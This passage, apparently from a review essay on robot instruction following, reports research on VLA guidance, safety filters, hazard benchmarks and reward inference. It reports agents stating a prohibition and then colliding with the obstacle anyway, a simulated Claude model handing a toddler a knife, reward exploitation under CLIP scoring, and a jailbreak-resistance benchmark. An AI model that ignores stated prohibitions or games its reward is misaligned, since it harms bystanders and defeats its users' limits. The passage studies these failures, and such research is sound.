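The most direct remedy is to record more than one task in each scene. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on a real arm with 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and zero, one or two of each alternative. They tested four alternative tasks ten times each. The robot succeeded in three of the 40 trials with no demonstrations of the alternatives, eight with one of each, and 22 with two of each. Forty trials is a small sample, but the improvement is large given that, even with two demonstrations of each alternative, the dominant task still had ten times as many. The extra demonstrations also gave the robot practice at the movements, so following the instructions more closely may account for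 only part of the gain.

New demonstrations take an operator's time. CAST saves some of that time by adding the alternatives to existing recordings, but it was designed for robots that navigate. A plausible different path through a corridor is probably easier to invent than a different grasp, because a small error in the fingers' position can make a grasping example useless.

LangForce instead changes what training rewards. Alongside imitation, it rewards a high value of

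log [π(a | o, ℓ) / p(a | o)]

which compares how likely the recorded movement is with and without the instruction. If the movement has a probability of 0.5 either way, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. If the instruction raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.8, the ratio is 8, which is worth three bits.

The network estimates the two cases with 64 extra tokens that gather information for the movement. Each token can use only what comes before it in the input, so the tokens carry information from the image alone when placed before the instruction, and from both the image and the words when placed after it. LangForce approximates the ratio by measuring how much the tokens help the network predict the instruction.

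This raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5% on four simulated tasks and from 47.8% to 52.6% on the humanoid tasks. The extra tokens alone accounted for 2.3 of the 11.3 points gained on the four simulated tasks. On a real arm trained to pick up four vegetables in the same scene, success rose from 71 to 97 of 120 trials. The vegetable test is the most direct test of whether the robot used its instructions, because it had to choose a vegetable by name, but the score doesn't distinguish picking the wrong vegetable from dropping the right one.

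No objective of this kind can recover a distinction that the recordings don't contain, and LangForce itself recommends collecting more ambiguous scenes as the long-term solution.

### Strengthening the words when the robot acts

A policy that responds weakly to words can also be corrected without retraining it. Fang and colleagues' method, counterfactual action guidance, calculates each block of commands twice, once with the instruction and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

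a′ = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

Here a₀ is the command without the instruction, a₁ is the command with it, and ω sets how much to exaggerate the difference between them. Suppose a sponge is to the right of the gripper and a cup to the left. Without an instruction, the policy would move the arm 4 cm to the right. With "pick up the cup", it would move the arm 1 cm to the right, a shift of 3 cm, but still towards the sponge. With ω = 1.5, the value Fang and colleagues use for π0.5, the command becomes 4 + 1.5 × (1 − 4) = −0.5, and the arm moves half a centimetre to the left. With ω = 3, it would move 5 cm to the left. Large values of ω make the arm less accurate, and the method has no effect if the instruction doesn't change the command.

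On LIBERO-CF, this raised π0.5's success from 13.2% to 16.8%. A version that uses a separate network, trained without words, for a₀ raised success to 21.7% and cut how often the robot completed the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%, a larger change than the gain in success. On a real arm, it raised success by 17.2 points on average. It also combined well with extra demonstrations. With two demonstrations of each alternative, the robot succeeded in 30 of 40 trials instead of 22. Calculating everything twice increased the time per block of commands from 80 to about 130 milliseconds.

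Zhang and colleagues got less encouraging results with the simpler version. It improved π0.5 on LIBERO-CF but lowered its success rate on the ordinary LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%. When the alphabet soup had been moved, π0.5 reached it in 21 of 50 trials without guidance and 5 with it. Guidance amplifies every effect of the words, including the instruction shortcut, so the arm usually went to the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place.

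Their own method treats the two routes separately. It multiplies the effect of the route through the image and cancels that of the direct route:

v′ = v + 5v_g − v_d

Here v is the direction in which the network would adjust the commands as it forms them from noise, v_g is the part due to the route through the image, and v_d is the part due to the direct route. This raised success from 16.6% to 40.8% on tasks where the requested grocery had moved, and lowered it by only 1.5 points on the ordinary tasks. It didn't help with the BBQ sauce, whose name the network had hardly connected with the image. Its success rate on LIBERO-CF was 18.2%, about the same as that of the simpler guidance.

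These gains support the view that much of the problem comes from training, since models can follow instructions better without any change to their weights. But even in its best result on LIBERO-CF, π0.5 fails to carry out nearly four in five requests.

The coffee-task study also attributes the problem to the design of the networks. Policies have to be small and fast enough to control a moving arm, and the study found that shrinking a vision-language model from eight billion parameters to two billion cut its score on finding described locations in images from 27.5 to 6.0. Extra training raised the smaller model's score to 29.5, but restricting it to one low-resolution image, which is all that many robots use, reduced the score to 7.5. This could explain why a robot throws away a computer mouse instead of a crumpled napkin. It is less likely to explain why a robot takes the ketchup when asked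 for the milk, since the same networks use words to choose among tasks in the goal group.

### Policies with broader training

Almost all of these figures, including every LIBERO result, come from fairly small networks fine-tuned on a narrow set of tasks. Fine-tuning on the real robots sometimes used fewer than 100 demonstrations. The figures therefore show what happens when someone adapts a general policy to their own kitchen or factory in the usual way. That is an important case, but they don't measure what the general policy could do before fine-tuning.

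Broader training does seem to preserve some response to words. In Fang and colleagues' experiments on a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 50% of trials with a cube and 60% with a small basketball, although its fine-tuning had included neither. In four of its five failures with the cube, it repeated the old habit. In Xu and Wu's tests, the version of π0.5 trained on DROID's varied scenes also responded to wording.

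The published scores for larger commercial policies mostly measure things other than whether the robot acts on its instructions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports a progress score for that model of 0.83 on tasks like those in its training and 0.76 on a test of generalising to new instructions. This drop is much smaller than in the counterfactual tests, but a new instruction may still match what the scene suggests, in which case a robot can score well out of habit. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), which announced the latest version in November 2026, emphasises dexterity, reliability and safety, all of which could improve without the robot following instructions any more closely.

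AMP1 doesn't learn from demonstrations, so it can't have learned to do a particular task whenever it sees a particular scene. It has to find the milk in the camera image before it can write a program that moves the arm there. Its high success rates on RoboLab and on a real arm fit this explanation, but neither result comes from a test that changed the requested object while keeping the scene the same.

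## Stating prohibitions in words and enforcing them on movement

A robot fetching milk can knock over a wine bottle on the way, even if the person has told it not to touch the bottle. The robot meets the goal of "fetch the milk" if the milk arrives, but it has to comply with the prohibition "don't touch the bottle" at every moment until the job is done. It can often pick up the milk carton again after dropping it, but it can't undo breaking the bottle.

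Suppose the job takes 30 seconds at 20 commands a second, or 600 steps, and each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of violating the prohibition. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.9999⁶⁰⁰, or about 6%. To get it below 1%, the risk per step would have to be under about 1 in 60,000.

The steps in a real movement aren't independent. The risk is close to zero while the arm crosses empty space and much higher as it passes the bottle, and one bad path can produce many violations in a row. Even so, the chance of at least one violation can't exceed the sum of the risks at each step, which is 6%, and it is lower when violations cluster.

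### A prohibition that exists only in the prompt

*SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a capable agent obeys a prohibition stated in words. It used SafeLIBERO, a suite from *VLSA* (2025) that adds an obstacle, such as a mug or a wine bottle, to LIBERO tasks, either next to the target or across the arm's natural path. The agent, GPT-6 Astra, was a language model that wrote programs to control a simulated arm and could also call stored skills and a VLA. Its prompt forbade touching the obstacle. A run counted as a collision if the obstacle moved by more than a millimetre.

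The agent completed the task in 50.0% of 320 runs, avoided a collision in 34.4%, and did both in only 18.8%. If a run lasts about 400 steps, avoiding collisions in 34.4% of runs corresponds to an average collision risk of less than 0.3% per step.

The agent had understood the prohibition. It identified the obstacle and repeated the rule in its written reasoning, but then often planned the shortest path, which went straight through the obstacle. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a similar result from an earlier benchmark, where many agents noticed hazards but didn't plan around them.

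Astra avoided collisions more often (62.5%) without the stored skills and the VLA, though it completed fewer tasks (34.4%). Some of those runs avoided the obstacle only because they failed before the arm got near it, but the share of runs that finished the task without a collision was also higher, at 30.9%. The skills came from scenes without obstacles, and the agent tended to replay them unchanged. Xu and colleagues also suspect that a rule at the start of a long conversation loses influence as images and tool results pile up after it.

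Training on safer demonstrations doesn't seem to be enough either. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) concludes that more varied data makes robots safer but doesn't fully solve the problem. According to Xu and colleagues, using ten times as many collision-free demonstrations in that work lowered the collision rate by less than three percentage points.

### Choosing a quantity and a limit

A separate program can check a prohibition at every step, but only if someone has expressed it as a limit on a measurable quantity. For example, "keep the cup upright" might become "keep the cup's tilt below 15 degrees".

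If the instruction to keep a cup upright is enforced as a limit on tilt, the limit can be set at the wrong number or apply to the wrong quantity. A straight-sided cup with a radius of 4 cm, filled with coffee to 1 cm below the rim, spills at about 14 degrees if it tilts slowly, when the tangent of the angle reaches 1/4. If the coffee is 3 cm below the rim, the cup can tilt to about 37 degrees. A limit of 15 degrees is too loose for the fuller cup and needlessly strict for the other. A level cup can also spill. A steady sideways acceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared tilts the surface of the coffee by about 14 degrees, which is enough to spill it from the fuller cup. The robot would obey the tilt limit and still spill the coffee, which the person wanted to prevent by asking for an upright cup.

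Adverbs such as "gently" are harder to translate because people mean different things by them. Tejwani, Velazquez and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-modality Force and Language Embeddings for Natural Human-Robot Communication*, asked ten people to grip the end of a robot arm and push it as phrases like "smoothly right" suggested. Each person did this for 42 phrases while a sensor recorded the force. In a second task, the arm made random movements with forces of 0.5 to 15 newtons, and the participants described what they felt using 18 expressions for direction and 12 words for manner, such as "softly" and "sharply".

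One network compresses each force recording into 16 numbers, and another does the same for each phrase. Both were trained to give matching recordings and phrases similar numbers, and mismatched ones dissimilar numbers. The system can therefore turn a phrase into a force that varies over time, or a force into a phrase.

To test how well the system put pushes into words, Tejwani and colleagues scored how close its words came in meaning to the participants' own, with 1 for identical words. The best version scored 0.58 for manner and 0.78 for the whole phrase. The phrase score is the average of manner and direction, so direction must have scored about 0.98. The scores measure similarity rather than the share of correct answers, and some of the manner words, such as "softly" and "lightly", are nearly synonyms. Even so, the gap suggests that a push reveals its direction much more clearly than the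 adverb someone would use to describe it.

Different people could also use very different forces for the same phrase. The researchers rescaled the forces to make participants comparable, so the network could learn that "softly" is softer than "greatly" without learning how many newtons either word means. A robot holding an object that breaks at 11 newtons needs to know the actual force in newtons.

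A physical therapist who worked with the researchers tells a patient that she will lift his leg gently and immediately starts to lift it, so he learns from the pressure of her hands what "gently" means.

A robot also has to measure the force it is supposed to limit, which is difficult with cameras alone. In *FORCA*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a program-writing agent readings from a force sensor in the robot's wrist. On a real robot, the agent lost contact less often when wiping and peeling than it did with only cameras.

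### Keeping every command within the limit

One way to enforce a written rule is to train an agent to respect it. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, describe an approach that goes back to work by Tsung-Yen Yang and colleagues in 2021. It translates a rule in ordinary language into a cost, and the agent then learns to

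maximise the average total reward, while keeping the average total cost ≤ H

where H is a chosen threshold. Suppose a run costs 1 if the robot spills anything and 0 if it doesn't. With H = 0.05, a robot that spills in one run out of 20 satisfies the condition. A limit on the average is therefore weaker than a prohibition. Setting H to zero would rule out spills in training, but the robot could still spill in a kitchen that differs from the ones it trained in.

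A control barrier function works on each command just before it reaches the motors. Let h be the margin between the robot's present state and the limit, so that the robot complies as long as h is zero or more. A filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is how fast the margin changes and α is a positive constant. The robot may use up its margin, but more and more slowly as the margin shrinks. Even if it always approaches as fast as the rule allows, the margin falls as e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

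Suppose a robot's hand must stay at least 0.2 m from a candle, and α is 2 per second. At a distance of 0.5 m, the margin is 0.3 m, so the hand may approach at up to 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 m/s. At 0.25 m, the margin is 0.05 m and the top speed is 0.1 m/s. At 0.2 m, the hand can't move closer, though it can still move sideways or away. If it ends up at 0.15 m, the margin is negative and it must retreat at 0.1 m/s or more.

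The filter needs up-to-date measurements. If it checked the hand's speed only at the start of a 0.8-second block of commands, a hand moving at 0.6 m/s could travel 0.48 m and finish 2 cm from the flame. If it checks 20 times a second, the hand can use up at most a tenth of its remaining margin between checks. This assumes the candle stays still. If someone is carrying the candle towards the robot, the filter also needs the candle's speed.

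### Letting a language model propose the limits

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses a language model to generate safety rules, so that people don't have to write one for each candle, laptop and balloon in a house. The system builds a three-dimensional map of the scene from camera images and labels the objects. It then queries GPT-4o about the held object and each object nearby. If the robot is holding a cup of water near a laptop, GPT-4o may return the rules that the cup mustn't pass above the laptop, that the robot should move cautiously near it, and that the gripper shouldn't rotate.

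The system turns "above the laptop" into a smooth shape that encloses the laptop and the space over it, and uses a barrier function to keep the gripper out of that shape. For "caution", it lowers the maximum approach speed, to a quarter of the usual value in one demonstration. Then, 45 times a second, the filter sends the motors the command closest to the original that satisfies all the strict limits.

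A person steered the arm through 40 movements with each type of filter. With a cup of water near some books, the arm violated at least one limit 70% of the time without a filter, and 65% of the time with a filter that covered collisions but not water. With the full filter, it violated none in this scene or any other. In a related test, people completed 132 tasks an hour with the filter on and 120 without it, so the limits didn't slow them down.

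The result shows that the filter enforces the limits it receives, but not whether those limits are the right ones. On a test set of more than 50 constraints, GPT-4o found 99% of those Brunke and colleagues had listed, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were on their list. Most of its errors would therefore make the robot overcautious. But the researchers adjusted the prompt until GPT-4o did well on this set, so it could do worse in a new kitchen. The 99% also covers only hazards the researchers had thought of.

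The filter doesn't guarantee "keep the cup upright", the requirement that matters most for the coffee. Brunke and colleagues penalised rotation instead of strictly limiting it, because a strict limit might sometimes have left the filter with no permissible command. The penalty cut the gripper's typical rotation speed by 75%, but it allows a tilt if the other limits require one. The experiments also used scenes where nothing moved unless the robot moved it.

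### Stopping a bad movement and finding a better one

*VLSA* applies a barrier function to a VLA in a system called AEGIS. In Xu and colleagues' comparison on SafeLIBERO, π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of runs on its own and 68.9% with AEGIS. Its overall success rate also rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, but on two-stage tasks it fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Such a filter can block a movement towards an obstacle but can't plan a route around it, so the arm may get stuck.

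In Xu and colleagues' system, the language model chooses the route, and a separate program checks it before the arm moves. If the route brings the gripper, or the object in it, within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it, the program rejects it and the model must propose another. Further checks cover the grasp and any stall along the way. With these additions, Astra completed 81.2% of tasks, avoided collisions in 91.9% of runs and did both in 78.1%. On a real arm with the older model GPT-5.5, the system raised collision avoidance from 45% to 82.5%, with 40 trials per condition. The additions also help the model plan, so the checks may not account for the whole gain.

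The instruction "don't touch the bottle" became "stay 12 cm away", and the arm still hit the obstacle in 8% of simulated runs. The program estimates the position of a box around the obstacle from camera images, and its guarantee doesn't cover parts of the bottle that stick out of the box. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) takes obstacle positions directly from the simulator to test control separately from perception, but a robot in a kitchen has to locate obstacles as well as avoid them.

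### Whether models recognise the hazards

A language model that proposes the limits must be able to identify what is dangerous and detect it in the scene. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test parts of this ability. The first, from *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), used questions based on hospital injury reports, and two leading models at the time matched people's answers in about 90% of cases.

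*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0. One part gives a model a picture and a written limit, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and asks it to point to the objects it may lift, which requires judging each object's weight from its appearance. The models current in September 2025 pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They did much better at identifying danger in words, where the best three averaged 92.3% at naming the likely injury in a written scenario. More time to reason reduced the errors, but a robot in motion may not have that time.

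These models are now more than a year old, but the gap persists in newer ones. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the written versions. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so these figures don't estimate how often such failures would happen in homes.

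The latest versions of ASIMOV test decisions instead of knowledge. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, correctly judges whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when unsure. The newest version, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, was released in November 2026 and covers deliberate attempts to get around a robot's safety rules, as EconoTimes reports in *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't include faults that occur at a particular moment or disturbances while the robot is moving. A high score therefore wouldn't show that a robot can stop in time when someone steps into its path.

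### Limits that apply to every instruction

Factories had to keep people safe around robots long before robots took spoken requests. ISO 10218-1:2025, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers the physical hazards of industrial robots in general, and ISO/TS 15066:2016 gives guidance on limiting the power and force of robots that work alongside people. Jindal and colleagues drew on both for the constraints in ASIMOV-2.0.

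Standards of this kind define safety in quantities engineers can measure, such as contact force or distance to a person. The limits depend on what a human body can tolerate and how quickly a machine can stop. Suppose a robot needs half a second to detect a person and come to rest. If the person is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s and its arm is moving towards them at 0.5 m/s, the gap can close by 1.05 m in that time. The robot must therefore begin to stop while the person is further away than that, regardless of its instructions.

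Parada says that a key requirement of the standards for robots that work with people is stopping when someone comes too close, and that Google's newer model is better at this. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A factory that needs a guarantee would still have to install a separate sensor and stopping mechanism.

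Limits on force and speed also have a narrower purpose than most instructions. For example, a grip that is harmless to a person's forearm can crush a paper cup.

### What the guarantee covers

One could argue that instructions are adequate once a person or a model has translated them into limits. A barrier function then enforces those limits over the 600 steps, so the robot no longer has to keep track of the prohibition. The experiments support much of this argument, since the same agent that ignored a rule in its prompt mostly complied once a program checked its routes.

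But the guarantee covers only the numerical limit, which may not capture what the speaker meant. A robot that never tilts the cup by more than 15 degrees can still spill the coffee, and no one could tell from the mathematics that tilt was the wrong quantity to limit. The guarantee also doesn't cover hazards that nobody listed. The chance of missing any one hazard may be small, but the chance of missing at least one grows with the number of hazards in a house, as it does with unstated requirements.

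General limits on speed and force make such omissions less dangerous. The energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter, whether or not the object it hits is on a list. A robot that moves slowly and presses lightly can therefore work with a less complete list, although it will take longer to bring the coffee, and a knife it carries can still injure someone at low speed.

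A limit can also be too strict. Suppose someone says "keep away from the candle" and later asks for it to be lit. A human helper would understand that the first request no longer applies, but the filter will stop the robot's hand 0.2 m from the wick until someone changes the distance setting.

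## Adding information through inference, feedback and questions

A human helper told to keep away from the candle can still light it when asked, because she takes the first instruction as evidence that the speaker wants to avoid a burn or a fire.

One possible reply to the sceptical argument is that an instruction doesn't have to rule out every unacceptable movement by itself if the listener treats it as evidence of what the speaker wants. The listener can combine it with what she already knows, and look for more evidence when that isn't enough. Grice described this reasoning informally, but a robot needs a rule for how much each sentence should change its estimate of what the speaker wants.

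### What to do and what is valuable

In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) work out such a rule for a game in which a guide advises tourists picking mushrooms. The guide can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or describe the value of one feature, such as "green is worth 2 points". Green adds 2 points to a mushroom's value, red adds 0 and blue subtracts 2. Spots add 1, a plain surface adds 0 and stripes subtract 1.

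The guide can see the three mushrooms in front of the tourist, but not the patches that the tourist will visit later without further advice. If the tourist will visit H patches in all, the usefulness of a sentence u is

U(u) = (1/H) × U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) × U_future(u)

where U_present is the average number of points the tourist earns here after hearing u, and U_future is the average for each later patch.

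Suppose the current patch has three red mushrooms, one spotted, one plain and one striped. A tourist told "Take the spotted red one" earns 1 point in this patch but only 0.25 points on average in later patches, because two thirds of them have no spotted red mushroom and the tourist then picks at random. A tourist told "Green is worth 2 points" has to guess in this patch and earns 0 points on average, but earns about 1.28 points in each later patch.

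The model's guide chooses a sentence with a probability proportional to exp(β × U(u)), where β measures how reliably she picks the more useful one. If these two sentences are her only options and β is 3, her choice depends on H as follows:

| Patches (H) | Usefulness of the instruction | Usefulness of the description | Chance that she gives the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 5% |
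| 2 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 51% |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 83% |

The same trade-off applies to instructions given in a kitchen. "Go round the table" protects the train set on this trip, while "I don't want anything on the floor to get broken" also protects whatever is on the hallway floor tomorrow.

Descriptions require more of the robot, though. A tourist can see at a glance which mushrooms are green, but a robot told that spills are bad still has to predict which accelerations will spill the coffee.

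### Working back from the sentence to the wish

A listener can run the guide's choice in reverse. If w stands for what the speaker values, Bayes' rule gives

P(w | u) ∝ P(u | w) × P(w)

Suppose a robot carrying the coffee is about to take the shortest path, and the person says "go round the table". The robot considers two explanations. She may care about something on the short path, and so value the long path at 1 and the short path at −1. Or she may care only about delay, and value the short path at 1 and the long path at 0. Before she spoke, the robot gave the first explanation a probability of 20%.

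With β = 3, a person who cares about something on the path would ask for the long way 99.8% of the time, and one who cares only about delay would do so 4.7% of the time. The probability of the first explanation therefore rises to

(0.998 × 0.2) / (0.998 × 0.2 + 0.047 × 0.8) = 84%

If people chose their words less carefully (β = 1), it would rise to only 45%. A robot that makes this inference has a reason to look for what she was protecting. One that takes the sentence literally goes round the table but may drive over the train set another day.

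The calculation only covers explanations that the robot considers. If the person said "go round the table" because the floor was wet, and the robot didn't consider that reason, it will attribute the instruction to the toys and may cross the next wet floor at full speed.

It can also generalise too far. In their shorter paper on the same model, Sumers and colleagues simulated a speaker who was thinking only about the present patch and a listener who assumed she was giving general advice. This listener did worse than one that took her literally. A robot could make the same mistake if someone getting dressed told it "don't come in" and it never entered the bedroom again. Sumers and colleagues address this by having the listener infer H as well as w. An instruction suggests that the speaker is thinking about the present, and a description suggests that she is thinking further ahead.

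To test the model on people, Sumers and colleagues had 99 participants each advise 28 tourists, choosing from nine instructions and 16 descriptions. Almost all participants (96) used both. They favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for those visiting two or four.

The researchers then gave the resulting 2,772 sentences to simulated listeners and measured how well each would do in patches the guide hadn't seen. The literal listener earned 0.79 points per choice, and the one that inferred both w and H earned 0.94. Listeners that assumed a fixed H earned 0.83 and 0.91. A tourist who picked at random would earn 0 and one who knew every value would earn 1.75, so the best listener earned slightly more than half as much from a single sentence as it would have with complete knowledge.

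People were also more truthful than the model. A guide who cared only about the tourist's score would sometimes exaggerate, for example by claiming that spots are worth 2 points, but participants regularly chose the true value even when an exaggeration would have earned more. A listener could therefore trust descriptions more than the model assumes.

This kind of inference addresses unstated requirements without the speaker having to say more. But much of the constraint then comes from the listener's prior beliefs and its list of possible explanations. The experiment had nine kinds of mushroom and used sentences whose meaning everyone knew. For a robot arm, writing a usable list of what a person might value is a large part of the problem.

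### Turning a sentence into a score

A robot can act on an estimate of what someone values by maximising it as a reward. In 2023, researchers tried a shortcut that left out the estimate and let a vision-language model judge pictures. They used CLIP, a network that represents an image and a piece of text as vectors, and trained a simulated humanoid with the reward

r = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

where x represents the current image of the humanoid and y a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The closer the match, the higher the reward. An optional adjustment used a second sentence, "a humanoid", to make the score depend less on features that every picture of the robot shares.

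The humanoid learned several poses in this way, without a demonstration or a hand-written reward. It often fell over after reaching the pose. The researchers blamed the training method rather than the reward, because the score dropped when the humanoid fell. In early trials with small versions of CLIP, they saw some behaviour that seemed to exploit the score, but it disappeared with larger versions.

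Even a network that judges poses perfectly from the final image would give the same score to a humanoid that lowers itself to its knees and one that drops onto them hard. The instruction constrains the movement only where the network can detect a difference.

Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, describe a more general problem with reducing an instruction to a single score. Even a short command such as "Cut down the tree" specifies both an action and an object, so an agent that cuts down something else has followed only part of the instruction. Networks that score how well behaviour matches text usually give some reward for partial matches, because their scores vary smoothly. They can also be insensitive to the order of events.

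Huang and colleagues show that, for a common type of learning algorithm, the push towards acceptable behaviour is proportional to G − G′, where G is the total reward for acceptable behaviour and G′ is the reward for behaviour that only partly matches the instruction. If a full match earns 1, raising the reward for a partial match from 0 to 0.5 halves this push, and a separate term then steers learning towards the partial match.

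They tested this in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which a player must do many things right before earning points. The instructions came from players' forums, and the scoring network learned from 5,000 labelled clips. Text rewards helped a basic learning algorithm, which struggled in all three rooms without them. But agents with text rewards learned more slowly than agents whose algorithm explores well by itself. The earlier successes of text rewards may therefore owe a lot to comparisons with weak algorithms.

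### Models that write rewards and revise them

Newer language models can write a reward as a program, train a policy with it, look at the result and try again. A developer can read the program to see which quantities count and by how much, which isn't possible with a single similarity score. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several models four hours, a graphics processor and control over the reward, the training environment and the network's design. GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview trained the best walking and balancing policies.

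Stating a goal as a reward is still difficult. In simple tasks whose goals are hard to express, such as keeping a pinball in the air, models generally did better by writing a controller directly than by designing a reward and training with it. No model got a simulated humanoid with 29 joints to stand up from the floor, whichever of these methods it used.

The person still supplies only a sentence, but the model decides what to measure. If it leaves out how hard the knees hit the floor, training will ignore the impact completely, as it did with CLIP. Unlike CLIP, the model can detect the cracked tile after a run and add a term for it.

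Berman and colleagues found that this kind of adjustment accounts for much of the recent progress. On the simple control tasks with a natural end, most generations of Claude did about equally well on their first attempts, but newer models improved far more on later attempts. Feedback is therefore useful to a robot even when no person provides it, if the robot can detect what went wrong.

### Corrections in words

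*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCHITECT, a system that uses human feedback because a person can often detect what the robot can't. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the instruction and writes a program for a Franka arm, using ready-made tools that find objects, propose grasps and plan paths. When the arm fails, a person says what to change. The model checks a record of the run to find the part of the program responsible, then rewrites it. It also saves the lesson as a short written "skill", which it reads before writing any later program.

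On eight tasks on a real robot arm, ARCHITECT succeeded in 81% of trials on average after at most five corrections per task, compared with 36% for the VLA π0.5. The VLA did better at putting a banana on a plate and a block in a basket, but it never closed a drawer, folded a cloth into a triangle or fetched a banana from under a cloth. ARCHITECT did each of these three tasks in at least 80% of trials.

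The comparison favours ARCHITECT, because an expert had corrected it on the same tasks and π0.5 had not been corrected. A fairer test of the corrections uses a vision-language model to write them instead of a person, and that version succeeded 38% of the time. Some of the difference between human and model corrections comes from faults in the robot's sensors. If the depth camera misjudges the height of a shelf, a person can see the gap under the box, but a model that relies on the same cameras may not detect it.

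One participant told the robot to keep lowering a pasta box until it touched the shelf, and not to release it so high that it would fall. The model turned this into a general skill for placing objects. The arm moves down by up to 25 cm, stops when it detects a force of 5 newtons, and only then opens its gripper. The participant identified contact with the shelf as the condition that mattered, without mentioning a force, and the model supplied the threshold. Five newtons would be too much for an object that breaks under a lighter touch, and someone would have to correct the skill again.

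Correcting a robot takes attention, but people need to do it less often once the robot has saved skills from earlier sessions. In a study with six participants, people corrected the robot an average of 4.67 times per trial when it had no saved skills, and 0.83 times when it had the skills from their earlier session on a different task. Without saved skills or corrections, the robot failed the second task for all six participants. With the skills alone, it succeeded for four, and the other two had each given only one correction in the earlier session. Six people are too few to estimate how many corrections a household would need.

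A single hint can be enough when a robot recognises an object but doesn't know how to hold it. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, describes a simulated test in which a language model identified a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. After a hint to hold the pot by its handles, the robot lifted it steadily with both arms.

Spoken corrections repair omissions and misreadings, and sometimes clumsy movement, as they did for the arm that a language model controlled through movement primitives. Language still supplies much of the constraint, because each correction rules out a specific fault. But the fault usually has to occur first, which people can accept when a robot drops a box of pasta but not when it could spill a pan of boiling water.

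### The same request in different words

Corrections and better wording can help only if the robot responds to what a sentence means and not just to its form. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking both systems to put an apple in a pan. They kept the objects in the same places and varied only the sentence.

| Instruction | π0.5 | ARCHITECT |
|---|---|---|
| "Put the red apple in the pan" | Succeeded | Succeeded |
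| "apple on pan" | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| "Take the apple and place it onto the pan" | Failed | Succeeded |
| "Onto the pan, place the apple" | Failed | Succeeded |
| A request to "relocate the fruit" to the pan | Failed | Succeeded |
| A plain description of about 40 words | Succeeded | Failed |
| A request that also specified the approach, grip and release | Failed | Succeeded |
| "Put the apple away" | Failed | Succeeded |

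π0.5's failures don't follow the amount of information in the sentence. Three words were enough, and so were 40, but it failed with an ordinary sentence that named the action, the object and the destination. With "put the apple away", which doesn't mention the pan, the arm moved about aimlessly. Adding detail about the grip made the robot fail a task it could do without that detail, much as the typists did worse when they had to think about one hand at a time.

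The test covers a single task, and each wording either always succeeded or always failed, which suggests few trials of each. But the results fit Xu and Wu's larger study, in which robots performed worse when people's instructions departed from the phrasing of the training data. Giving such a robot more precise instructions may therefore reduce its performance.

ARCHITECT handled all but the long description and "move the apple", which gives no destination. But the test recorded whether the apple reached the pan, so success with the detailed request doesn't show that ARCHITECT approached from overhead or aligned its gripper as instructed.

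### Showing as well as telling

Some requirements are easier to show than to describe. A person can draw a line across a camera image to indicate a route round the train set. If the line has 20 points, and each can fall in any of 10,000 small squares, it carries at most 266 bits, about twice as much as three seconds of speech. The true figure is lower because neighbouring points lie close together. Drawing the line takes a few seconds and needs a screen. It makes an instruction less vague about place, but a flat line doesn't specify height, speed or grip force.

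A demonstration gives all the joint positions, and the forces too if the robot has the sensors, but it doesn't show which of these the person cares about. If she guides the arm to the left of a vase while keeping the cup level, the robot can't tell from one example whether passing on the left matters or only keeping the cup level. She can settle this by saying "either side is fine, but keep it level". The instruction identifies the performance variable, which is the cup's tilt, and the demonstration supplies a value for it.

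ARCHITECT cites an earlier system, by Michael Murray and colleagues, that writes robot programs from a spoken explanation and a visual demonstration. A VLA usually needs more training to learn from demonstrations. Chen and colleagues note that adapting a model with seven billion parameters takes hours on dedicated hardware, even with only a thousand demonstrations. This training can correct a robot that doesn't move as instructed, but much of the constraint then comes from the demonstrations rather than the instructions.

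### Inspecting the scene

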